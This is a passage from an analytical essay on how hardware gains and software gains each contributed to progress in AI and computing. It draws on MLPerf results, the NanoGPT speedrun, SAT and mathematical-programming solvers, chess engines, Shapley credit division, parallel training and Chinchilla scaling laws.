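Shorter number formats raise the peak rate of chips built for them. On any chip, they also reduce the bytes to fetch, which matters more for token generation. With 4-bit parameters, the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4 billion bytes instead of 16 billion, and the minimum time per token falls from about 4.7 milliseconds to 1.2. The chip doesn't need 4-bit circuits for this, since the program can expand the numbers after fetching them. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Aware Quantization* (2025) presents a search procedure that chooses the number of bits for each layer to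 raise the model's arithmetic intensity without losing too much accuracy.

Training is harder to speed up this way because it is more often compute-bound, so it needs the special circuits, and because rounding errors can build up over a long run. It also needs a recipe for deciding which steps can safely use short numbers, and such recipes now exist for 4-bit training. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that 4-bit runs met the accuracy requirements of MLPerf, the industry's standard speed tests, and AMD (2026) introduced its own 4-bit recipe in June. NVIDIA also reports training the language model Llama 3.1 405B 2.7 times as fast as before, but with twice as many chips, so the speedup per chip was about 1.35×.

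Utilisation can fall even as a program gets faster, because a chip's peak rate depends on the number format. Suppose a program achieves 600 trillion operations a second on a chip with a 16-bit peak of 1,000 trillion. It then switches to 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is 2,000 trillion, and achieves 900 trillion. The program runs 1.5 times as fast, but utilisation has fallen from 60% to 45%. The gain needed both the 8-bit circuits and software that could use them, so whether an engineer records it as a better peak rate or as better software is an accounting choice.

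### What new software adds on unchanged chips

MLPerf is useful for measuring gains in speed alone because its rules fix the quality of the result. Its training tests measure how fast a system trains a model to a target quality, according to *Benchmark Suite Results* from MLCommons, the consortium that runs the tests. MLCommons repeats the tests every few months, so the same chip is often tested again with newer software.

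NVIDIA's GB300 system first entered the inference tests in 2025 and returned six months later, in April 2026. NVIDIA gives these speeds per chip:

| Model and test | 2025 tokens per second | 2026 tokens per second | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

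The server tests require the system to answer requests promptly as they arrive, while the offline tests let it process them all in large batches. Both models gained more in the server tests, where they had initially been slower than in the offline tests. NVIDIA attributes the gains to using faster low-level routines, merging several routines into one (which reduces reads and writes to main memory) and dividing requests more evenly among chips.

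The 2.77× gain is high for six months of software work. The 2025 entry was the chip's first, when its software was new, and DeepSeek-R1 was also new to the tests. Lambda, which rents out AI chips, found only 9% more throughput from six months of updates on the B200, an older chip whose software had already matured. By September 2026, NVIDIA was reporting software gains of up to 1.6× over the April results, which is still substantial but again the best case.

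Training gives a cleaner view of utilisation. Between roughly March and June 2026, NVIDIA raised the rate at which GB300 chips trained DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations a second per chip, a gain of 1.27×. The company puts separate figures on four changes:

- It merged routines and took the ordinary processor, which had been issuing instructions to the AI chips, out of the loop, for a gain of more than 8%.
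- It overlapped communication between chips with computation, for 8%.
- It streamlined the step that decides which part of the model handles each token, for 5%.
- It divided the model more evenly among groups of chips, for 4%.

Multiplied together, these gains come to 1.27×, as the formula would predict if they were independent. The close match is partly luck, because NVIDIA also attributes some of the speedup to 8-bit arithmetic in attention but gives no figure for it. The size of a gain also depends heavily on the model. The first change made DeepSeek-V3 train 8% faster and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B train 93% faster.

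The benefit of a new chip also varies from program to program. NVIDIA (2026) compared its new Vera Rubin system with the GB300 on seven training tests. Per chip, Vera Rubin was twice as fast on DeepSeek-V3, 1.6 times as fast on two small language models and 1.4 times as fast on a recommendation system. Each chip's peak rate was the same in every test. The speedups differed because the programs spent different shares of their time on work that the new chip does faster.

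### The NanoGPT speedrun

Software can shorten a run by cutting the number of operations or by raising utilisation. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, makes it possible to compare the two. Contestants race to train a small language model, with about 124 million parameters, until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28. They all use the same machine, with eight H100 chips. Since the target and the machine never change, any improvement comes from software.

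The target in the NanoGPT speedrun is the loss that Andrej Karpathy reached in early 2024 when he reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record time fell from his 45 minutes to 3 minutes in January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. By May 2026 it was 81.2 seconds, about 33 times as fast as Karpathy's run. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted four recent contributions credited to AI agents as of April.

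The May record shows how a typical improvement works. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) recounts dozens of failed experiments before one success, an adjustable gate on part of the attention computation. The model learned slightly more from each training step, so the team could drop 30 steps, which saved 0.6 seconds without making the chips run faster.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), asked whether this is true of the contest as a whole. He used AI models to estimate from the contest's records how many tokens and operations each winning run needed, then compared the operations with the wall-clock time. The two fell almost in proportion. The total gain from 2024 to 2026 was roughly 30×, and everything other than fewer operations contributed a factor of only about 1.1, which implies that operations fell about 27-fold. Gundlach also had an AI model sort the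 records by type of innovation. Changes to the network's design were the largest group, though he notes that many records combined several changes and that the sorting is subjective.

The 1.1 is a net figure. A new training method can lower utilisation even as it cuts operations, and if engineers then tune the code until utilisation recovers, their work doesn't appear in the comparison. Gundlach's main caveat is that Karpathy's program already used FlashAttention, merged routines and other optimisations, so contestants had little utilisation left to gain. The model is also small enough to train on one machine. Much of NVIDIA's 1.27× gain on DeepSeek-V3 came from coordinating very many chips, a problem that hardly arises with eight. The speedrun therefore can't settle the dispute among researchers over how much utilisation has improved in large training runs.

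Gundlach puts the rate of progress at about 1.61× a year by spreading the total gain over the seven years since GPT-2 appeared, although the contestants achieved all of it in about two. This is defensible because the contest began from a 2019 design and many of the early records adopted ideas that others had published in between. But the contest didn't cover most of the period over which he averages. Experiments by Gundlach's group imply a gain of only 2.85× for 2019–2023, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77×. He suspects that some speedrun tricks don't work on larger models, that contestants have tuned their programs too closely to this one target, and that his group's experiments missed some innovations.

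The evidence is mixed on whether the speedrun gains carry over to larger models. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the innovations probably won't. Yet when contestants applied the speedrun methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were only slightly smaller. The contest also fixes the training data, so the 1.61× rate excludes any benefit from better data. Gundlach's rough adjustment for better data would raise the rate to about 2.2×.

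Gundlach argues that companies put effort into utilisation, even if it adds so little, because work on data movement and parallel computing often makes it possible to train a model that would otherwise be impractically large. The gain is then a higher level of performance, which a contest with a fixed target doesn't measure.

Gundlach used training costs to estimate what better utilisation might have contributed before 2024. Training the largest version of GPT-2 cost up to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy matched that model for $672 in 2024. Over those years the price of a unit of peak computation fell about 11-fold, and Karpathy used about a third as many operations, mainly because his data was better and repeated less. Dividing $50,000 by 11 and by 3 gives about $1,500, which is 2.25 times what Karpathy spent, and the estimate attributes that remaining factor to better utilisation. Gundlach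 warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four, largely because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many passes GPT-2's training made through its data, so the true contribution might be negligible or fairly large.

The choice of number format adds to the uncertainty. Gundlach uses a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100, about twice the 16-bit peak that Zadouri and colleagues give for the same chip. With the 16-bit figure, the hardware gain falls to about 5.5× and the remaining factor, attributed to utilisation, doubles to 4.5×.

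The same choice affects longer comparisons. In January 2026, Karpathy reported that he could train a model slightly better than GPT-2 for about $73 in three hours on H100 chips (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000 and took a week. The cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5× a year, because of hardware, software and data together. Dividing by 11 for the hardware leaves about 55× for everything else, while dividing by 5.5 leaves about 110×.

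## Experiments that pair old and new software with old and new machines

Gundlach calculated the contribution of better utilisation by division, so any error in his hardware figure also affects that result. A more direct method is to run both the old and new programs on both the old and new machines. Comparing the two programs on one machine shows the effect of software, and comparing one program across the two machines shows the effect of hardware. The four results together show whether the effects combine as people assume.

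Older estimates relied on published records. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) used records from six fields, from board games to physics simulation, and is the source of the estimate Brundage cited, that software gains were 50–100% as large as hardware gains. Grace warned that the data were often noisy. Her draft, quoted in *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, includes a calculation that became 43 million times faster, with a factor of about 1,000 from processors and 43,000 from algorithms. Those factors multiply exactly to the total, which suggests that somebody measured one and calculated the other from it.

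### Logic solvers on a 1999 PC and a 2019 server

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to determine whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new SAT solvers on a 1999 PC with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and on a 2019 server with a 3 GHz Xeon. They gave each solver 200 formulas and 15 minutes per formula, and counted how many it solved.

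| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| *Average of the old solvers* | *53* | *80* |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| *Average of the new solvers* | *94* | *191* |

On average, the old solvers solved 27 more formulas on the new machine than on the old one, and the new solvers solved 41 more than the old solvers did on the old machine. If these gains had added up, the new solvers would have solved about 121 formulas on the new machine. They solved 191, so each improvement helped much more when combined with the other.

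New software on the old machine beat old software on the new machine by 94 formulas to 80. But if each side can use whichever of its three solvers does best on each formula, they tie at 124. From this narrow result, Fichte and colleagues reasonably concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

Individual solvers differed widely from the averages. Twenty years of hardware progress let Grasp solve three more formulas and siege 56 more. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, solved the most formulas on the new machine but did worse than the other two new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they suspected that its data structures and search settings suit modern hardware. If so, some of its advantage comes from software and hardware working together.

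They also tested programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had written solvers in the style of several periods without any hardware tricks. His simplest solver guesses a value for a variable, follows the consequences and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It solved six formulas on the old machine and four on the new one. When a second program simplified the formulas first, the solver managed four on the old machine and 45 on the new one, so the simplification helped a great deal on the 2019 machine but not on the 1999 one. Knuth's more modern solver also records the cause of each contradiction to avoid repeating the mistake. It solved 31 formulas on the old machine and 98 on the new one.

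Some of the design choices favour software. The formulas came from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, and developers had often used this set to tune their solvers, which helps the new software. Each solver could use only one processor core and 512 MB of memory, although the new machine had 128 GB. Those limits kept the comparison fair to the old PC but left out much of the improvement in hardware.

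### Planning problems that old code couldn't finish

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues studied software that finds the cheapest plan within a set of constraints. In a linear program, the quantities can take any value, such as how much power each plant should generate. In a mixed-integer program, some must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send, which usually makes the problem much harder.

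Koch and colleagues couldn't test all four pairings of old and new solvers with old and new machines, because the new solvers wouldn't run on 32-bit machines from 2001. They measured the software gain by running old and new solvers on the same modern PC, and the hardware gain by running old solvers on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on that PC. For each period, they used the fastest time any leading solver achieved on each problem.

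| | Hardware gain | Software gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 20× | 9× | 180× |
| Mixed-integer programs | 20× | 50× | 1,000× |

The last column assumes that new solvers would gain as much from the new machine as old ones did, and the SAT results are a reason to doubt that. The hardware figure also averages values ranging from about 7×, when other programs kept the new PC busy, to more than 45×.

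Koch and colleagues ran nine problems with old code on the old machine and with new code on the new one. The combined speedup ranged from 33× to almost 44,000×. The problem with the largest speedup took more than 32 hours with the old pairing and 2.7 seconds with the new one.

Most of the largest gains came from doing less work. A mixed-integer solver first ignores the requirement that some quantities be whole numbers. If the answer calls for 3.4 lorries, the solver splits the problem into one version with at most three and another with at least four. It repeats this for each version, dropping any that can't beat the best plan so far. The old code created 28,354 of these subproblems for the 32-hour problem, while the new code needed only one.

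The software gain of 50× covers only problems that both old and new solvers could solve. In a 2017 benchmark of 240 problems, there were 149 that no old solver could solve within a day, even on the modern PC. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on those problems.

These problems have no speed-up factor because the old solver did not finish them, which leaves no old time to divide by. A tester can invent one by assuming that the old solver finished exactly at its time limit, but the result then depends on the limit. Koch and colleagues showed that a one-hour limit gives an average speed-up of 37× and a 24-hour limit gives 335×. Counting each failure as a hundred times the 24-hour limit gives 8,125×. They reported the 50× speed-up separately from the 149 problems, which seems by far the best way to report such results.

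The old solvers could eventually finish nearly all the linear programs, so progress there was mostly in speed. In mixed-integer programming, progress was largely in level, if a day counts as ample time. Faster machines alone would have added little, because only 14 problems took the old solvers between two and 24 hours. A machine twelve times as fast would have let the old solvers finish only those 14 more within two hours.

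Koch and colleagues also found that hardware and software had begun to develop in conflicting ways. New processors mostly add cores, which can work on many subproblems at once, while new algorithms are designed to avoid creating subproblems. A solver that has only one subproblem left can't make much use of eight cores. None of the leading solvers used graphics chips in 2020, but that has changed. Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, include graphics chips among the recent advances, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes their growing use for linear programs. Filling the missing cell will be even harder for solvers that need a graphics chip.

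Some of the people who measure progress in solvers work for companies that sell them. Hernandez and Brown (2020) note in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company, designed and analysed a well-known 21-year comparison of linear programming software on fixed hardware. At least one of Koch's co-authors worked for FICO, which makes another of the solvers. Koch et al. acknowledge a related bias in their paper, which is that developers had tuned the new solvers on the benchmark problems. This may exaggerate the software gain.

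### Chess engines across the decades

Chess allows longer comparisons because ratings exist for programs and machines going back to the 1980s. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke imitated older machines by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a leading chess program of the 2010s, could examine. He estimated that the program would have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC, three years before IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer beat Kasparov. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), he used better data on real PCs and moved that date to 1997. Commercial PC programs reached the same level only around 2006, so better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

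A faster machine adds many more Elo points when the starting speed is low than when it is high. When Hippke cut Stockfish 8 from 17.5 million positions per move to 1.1 million, its rating fell by 97 points. Another sixteenfold cut, from 68,000 positions to 4,300, lowered its rating by 899 points.

To test an old engine on new hardware, Hippke first tried Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s. It lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish, so the result couldn't show how much weaker it was. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) therefore compares two engines closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Good PC processors became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish over that period, but the old version needed about 32 times the computation to match the new one.

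Stockfish 3 gained 189 points when given eight times the computation. That is half the 379-point gap between the versions in a rating list that covers many engines, but only 30% of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's matches against itself, which tend to exaggerate differences. Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30–50% of the progress, though he tested only very fast games.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites work by Tom Adamczewski, who found that hardware was about twice as important as software over a longer period of computer chess history. This differs from Hippke's result, but both may be right, since Stockfish improved unusually fast in the years Hippke studied.

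The result also depends on which machine is used for the comparison. Some new algorithms are better on any machine, but others are better only on faster ones. Running the new program on the old machine misses the second kind of improvement, while comparing both programs on the new machine credits all of it to software. Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points on a 1990s-class PC. A test on that PC would undervalue Leela's software, which performs best on graphics chips.

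### A 1989 neural network retrained in 2022

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits. This was one of the first practical uses of the training method behind today's models. Andrej Karpathy repeated the work in 2022, first with methods close to the original and then with modern ones. The figures in italics are calculated, rather than taken from actual training runs.

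| | 1989 workstation | 2022 laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 3 days, 5.0% errors | 90 seconds, 4.1% errors |
| Modern methods | *almost 12 days, 1.6% errors* | *about 6 minutes,* 1.6% errors |

The laptop made training about 3,000 times as fast, and the modern methods removed about 60% of the errors. This is close to a clean split, with speed from hardware and level from software. (The drop from 5.0% to 4.1% isn't a hardware effect. The original images no longer exist, so Karpathy rebuilt the set from a similar collection.)

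He added the modern methods one at a time and counted mistakes on 2,007 test digits. A new way of scoring the network's answers raised the count from 82 to 87. A newer training algorithm lowered it to 72. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel, to give the network more varied examples, lowered it to 43. The last reduction, to 32, came mostly from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't depend too much on any of them. The shifted images and dropout both required more passes through the data, so training took almost four times as long.

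The 3,000× speedup came only partly from hardware, because Karpathy also replaced the original Lisp software and used a simpler training algorithm. Training became slower when he tried NVIDIA's A100, a far more powerful chip than the laptop's. The network was tiny and learned from one image at a time, so the A100 had too few calculations to run in parallel. He estimated that changing the software to process all the images together on such a chip could speed up training by another factor of 100.

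Better software could not have kept raising performance indefinitely on a 1989 machine. Karpathy soon ran out of methods that helped, and a miniature version of a more recent network design did worse than the old design at that size. He thought further large gains would need a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer.

### Language models on personal machines

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, compared language models and chips over a much shorter period. They tested more than 20 models that can run on personal machines on eight kinds of chip, using about a million chat and reasoning questions. Their measure divides the share of questions answered successfully by the power the chip draws.

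| Year | Model and chip | Success rate | Success rate per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 |

Success rate per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues split into 3.1× from models and 1.7× from hardware. The 3.1× is the rise in the success rate, and the 1.7× matches the fall in power that the table implies, from about 293 watts to 171. A chip that draws less power may also finish sooner, which watts don't reflect. Dividing the success rate by the energy used per question instead gives an 18-fold gain, with 3.1× from models and 5.9× from hardware. Whether models or hardware contributed more therefore depends on the measure. Both measures are reasonable, since power matters more for a laptop that overheats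 and energy matters more for one that runs on a battery.

Either split attributes the higher success rate entirely to the models, although they needed the new hardware to achieve it. With 4-bit parameters, GPT-OSS-120B takes up about 60 GB. It fits in the M4 Max's 128 GB of memory but not in the Quadro's 24 GB, so a single 2023 card couldn't have held the 2025 model. Some of the gain attributed to hardware may also come from the models, because the number of parameters a model uses for each token affects both power and waiting time.

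Comparing chips on the same models avoids this problem. NVIDIA's B200 data-centre chip achieved 1.4 times the M4 Max's success rate per watt and 1.6–2.3 times its success rate per unit of energy.

### Dividing the credit

Even with all four results, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between hardware and software. At the mixed-integer averages of 20× from hardware and 50× from software, a job that used to take 1,000 minutes takes one minute with both improvements. If the new machine comes first, it cuts the time to 50 minutes, saving 950, and the new software then saves 49. If the software comes first, it saves 980 minutes and the machine saves only 19. The same machine therefore accounts for 95% of the saving in the first case and 2% in the second.

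One solution is to count doublings of speed instead of minutes. A 20× gain is about 4.3 doublings and a 50× gain about 5.6, out of roughly ten in total. In terms of logarithms, hardware's share is

log 20 ÷ log 1,000 = 43%,

and software's is 57%. The order no longer matters, because a 20× gain is worth the same number of doublings whether it comes first or second. The same calculation gives hardware 58% for linear programs and 39% for the 43-million-fold speed-up in Grace's draft. For Stockfish, with 8× from hardware and 32× from software, it gives hardware 38%, which falls between Hippke's two figures. In the language model study, hardware gets 32% of the gain per watt and 61% of the gain per unit of energy.

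Log shares work only if the gains from hardware and software multiply. In the SAT experiment, the new machine multiplied the old solvers' average by 1.5, and the new software multiplied the old machine's average by 1.8. Together they should then have produced a 2.7-fold rise, but the actual rise was 3.6-fold. Log shares also require a finite speed-up, so they can't be calculated for the 149 problems that the old solvers never finished.

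The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, doesn't need the gains to multiply. It takes every order in which the improvements could arrive, works out what each one adds in that order, and averages the results. For the SAT solvers, there are only two orders:

| | Formulas added by hardware | Formulas added by software |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware first | 27 | 111 |
| Software first | 97 | 41 |
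| Average | 62 | 76 |

Hardware gets 45% of the credit and software 55%. If each team may use its best solver for each formula, the shares are exactly equal. These shares don't show how much the improvements depended on each other. Of the 138 extra formulas, hardware alone would have added 27 and software alone 41, and the other 70 needed both. Shapley's method gives each side half of those 70, which is a fair convention but doesn't show what caused them.

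Hardware's share still depends on the unit, even with Shapley averages. For the 1,000-minute job, hardware accounts for 48.5% of the minutes saved but 43% of the doublings. Minutes make sense for measuring total waiting time, and doublings make sense for comparing rates of progress.

Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley averages to study image recognition between 2012 and the early 2020s. They wanted to divide the credit among algorithms, compute and training data, which requires results for combinations that nobody had trained, such as 2012 methods with a much later model's compute. They therefore fitted a formula to published results for 124 models on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and used it to predict the missing results:

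accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The formula for accuracy multiplies two terms, C and D. C rises with the logarithm of compute, D rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, and both rise with the year, which stands for better algorithms. Because the formula multiplies the terms, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy, however much there is of the other. Improvements in compute, data and algorithms can arrive in six different orders, and Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over all six.

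| Improvement | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | no increase |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Algorithms contributed most of the early progress, while compute and data mattered more later. When Erdil and Besiroglu instead measured accuracy in log-odds, where a step from 98% to 99% is much larger than one from 50% to 51%, their shares of the progress changed by less than three percentage points.

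The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. Quite different settings of the formula sometimes fitted the data almost equally well, and anything else that improved steadily with time, such as low-level code for graphics chips, is counted as algorithmic progress. The compute column combines the effects of better chips, more chips and longer training.

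## How more compute raises the level

Compute accounts for much of the later progress in image recognition, but a faster machine raises the level of performance only if someone gives it a larger computation, since it would otherwise do the same work in less time. Two formulas about processors that share work describe these two uses.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that steps which can't be split up limit the benefit of extra processors. Suppose such steps take a share s of a job's running time on one processor, and the rest divides perfectly among n processors. Then

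speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

Suppose a job takes 20 hours on one chip, and one of those hours is spent on steps that can't be split among chips. A hundred chips finish the job in 1 hour 11 minutes, 16.8 times as fast, and no number of chips can finish it in less than an hour.

John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories replied in 1988 that people who get a bigger machine rarely run the old job on it. They keep the time fixed and enlarge the job. If s is now the indivisible share of the time on the large machine, the work done in that time grows by

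scaled speedup = s + (1 − s) × n.

With a hundred chips and the same 20 hours, someone can do one hour of work that can't be split and then run every chip for the other 19. One chip would need 1,901 hours to do all of that, so the job is about 95 times as large as one chip could finish in 20 hours. Gustafson's group measured gains of more than 1,000 times this way on a machine with 1,024 processors.

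The two formulas agree. The indivisible hour is 5% of the small job but only 0.05% of the large one, and Amdahl's formula also gives 95 if s is 0.05%. Amdahl's law describes a gain in speed, while Gustafson's describes a gain in the size of the job. The gain in size becomes a gain in level if bigger jobs give better results. It is this large only if the indivisible part doesn't grow with the job.

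### Spreading one training run over many chips

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of them run the model, and roughly four work out how to change the parameter. For N parameters and D tokens, the compute is therefore

C ≈ 6ND.

DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022) had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which required 5.9 × 10^23 operations. One chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation would need 47 years to do this training. With 1,024 such chips, it would take under 17 days if software could divide the work perfectly. The parallel software in Brundage's second link does this dividing.

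At each step of training, the program processes a batch of text, works out the gradient (how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter) and adjusts all the parameters slightly. The simplest way to divide this work among chips is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment. DistBelief let its copies send updates without waiting for one another, so some updates were out of date when they arrived. Large runs now usually wait for all the groups to finish before adjusting the parameters.

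A big model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers also divide the model itself. They can split each layer's calculations across several chips, which must then exchange results within every layer and so need very fast links. Or they can put successive layers on different chips, like stations on an assembly line. With p chips and a batch cut into m pieces, each chip is idle for (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time while the line fills and empties. For 8 chips and 32 pieces, that is 18%.

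Averaging the gradients takes time too. Suppose the 1,024 chips work in groups of eight on batches of 4 million tokens. Each step takes 4.1 seconds of arithmetic. Each chip also has to send about 35 billion bytes of gradients, which takes 0.7 seconds over a link that carries 50 billion bytes a second. Good software sends some gradients while the chips are still computing others, so the exchange adds little time. With 8,192 chips, the arithmetic takes only 0.5 seconds, and each step is limited by the 0.7-second exchange. Eight times as many chips then make training at most 5.9 times as fast, and in this arrangement adding more wouldn't make it any faster. The run has 350,000 steps, and each depends on the result of the one before, so it can't take less than 2.8 days.

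A bigger batch does more arithmetic per exchange and so keeps more chips busy, but it has its own limit. A gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate, and a larger batch improves it. Once most of the noise has gone, more text barely improves the step. McCandlish and colleagues, then at OpenAI, fitted this in 2018 with two formulas:

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

tokens = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

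B is the batch size, S_min and D_min are the minimum numbers of steps and tokens needed to reach the target loss, and B_crit is the critical batch size. Doubling the batch from B_crit, with twice as many chips, cuts the number of steps by a quarter. The run becomes 1.33 times as fast but needs 1.5 times as many tokens. The critical size rises as the loss falls, so better models can make use of larger batches and therefore more chips.

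Gustafson's condition holds only in part. A bigger run usually involves more text and often more steps, so the work that has to be done in order grows, though more slowly than the total work.

### What a bigger run buys

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained Chinchilla, fitted the loss of more than 400 models with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here B is a fitted constant, not the batch size. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because even a perfect predictor couldn't know exactly what a writer will put next. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, one from having too few parameters and one from having too little data. Improving one doesn't shrink the other, so a huge model trained on little text still has a large data term.

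For a fixed amount of compute, the best split between parameters and data is the one at which moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps. That happens when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. With Hoffmann's exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the best N grows as C^0.45 and the best D as C^0.55. Substituting these into the formula gives

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α + β)) = C^(−0.154).

Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or 0.70, a cut of 30%. Halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

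Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data in 2024 and got somewhat different exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37. With these, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34%, and halving that loss takes about 50 times the compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the well-known rule of 20 tokens per parameter an empirical calibration, since it doesn't follow cleanly from the fitted coefficients, and stresses that the rule is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget.

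Some papers report much smaller exponents. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reads an exponent of about 0.048 off a Chinchilla graph, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 10%. That exponent describes the total loss, including the part that no amount of compute can remove. In Hoffmann's published formula, going from 10^20 to 10^21 operations lowers the total loss from 2.60 to 2.33, or 10%, while going from 10^24 to 10^25 lowers it from 1.91 to 1.85, or just over 3%. The part that compute can remove falls by 30% both times.

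*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving out the constant E leads researchers to underestimate the exponents badly. With E included, a power law fitted the effect of data with about one twenty-fourth of the mean squared error of the best exponential curve. The paper still proposes replacing the Chinchilla formula with a small neural network fitted to the results, so the broad pattern is better supported than the formula. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also found that a power law plus a constant closely fitted the results for each family of models trained for the study, though each family had its own exponent.

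The exponent also seems to stay the same when chips communicate less often. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* converts results from distributed training with local optimisation, in which groups of chips take several steps between exchanges, and again gets 0.048. That is encouraging for anyone who lacks fast links between chips, although the losses can still differ when the exponents are equal.

To get from loss to level, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use a simple model. If a model has a reducible loss of L per token, it gets each token right with a probability of about e^(−L). For an answer of T tokens that all have to be right,

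accuracy = e^(−L × T).

With a loss of 0.01 and an answer of 100 tokens, accuracy is 37%. Halving the loss raises it to 61%. By the same formula, the model is right half the time on answers of 0.69/L tokens, which is 69 tokens before the loss halves and 139 after. Halving the reducible loss therefore doubles the length of task the model can manage at a fixed accuracy, which is a gain in level in the sense used here. At Hoffmann's exponents, halving the loss requires about 90 times the compute.

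This idealisation treats errors as independent and fatal, whereas real models can correct their mistakes, and most questions can be answered in many acceptable wordings. It still helps explain why benchmark scores usually follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, staying low at first, then climbing fairly steeply and flattening out near 100%. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a programmer who only needs short pieces of code to be right will eventually see little difference between models, while one who wants to hand over ever longer tasks will keep seeing differences.

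### Where the extra compute came from

For leading models since 2018, the growth rates given earlier for the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of training runs multiply to about a 3.6-fold increase in compute a year. With Hoffmann's exponents, that increase would cut the reducible loss by 18% a year even if algorithms did not improve. Faster chips alone would cut it by only 5% a year, more chips alone by 8% and longer runs alone by 6%.

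Training runs can't keep getting about 50% longer every year. At that rate, a three-month run would become a year-long one in a little over three years, and newer chips and methods would probably overtake it before it finished.

The trend may already have changed for single runs. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later training of a smaller model. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, now at Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many had used far fewer. A run of 10^26 operations would keep 30,000 of the chips in the earlier example busy for about three months. Some of the models below that level advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish's colleague Jared Kaplan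 thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run.

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Much of it now goes into experiments, generating training data, and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The compute used in a final training run doesn't include the experiments or data generation, so it has become a poor guide to how much compute went into reaching a model's level of performance.

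### More compute for each question

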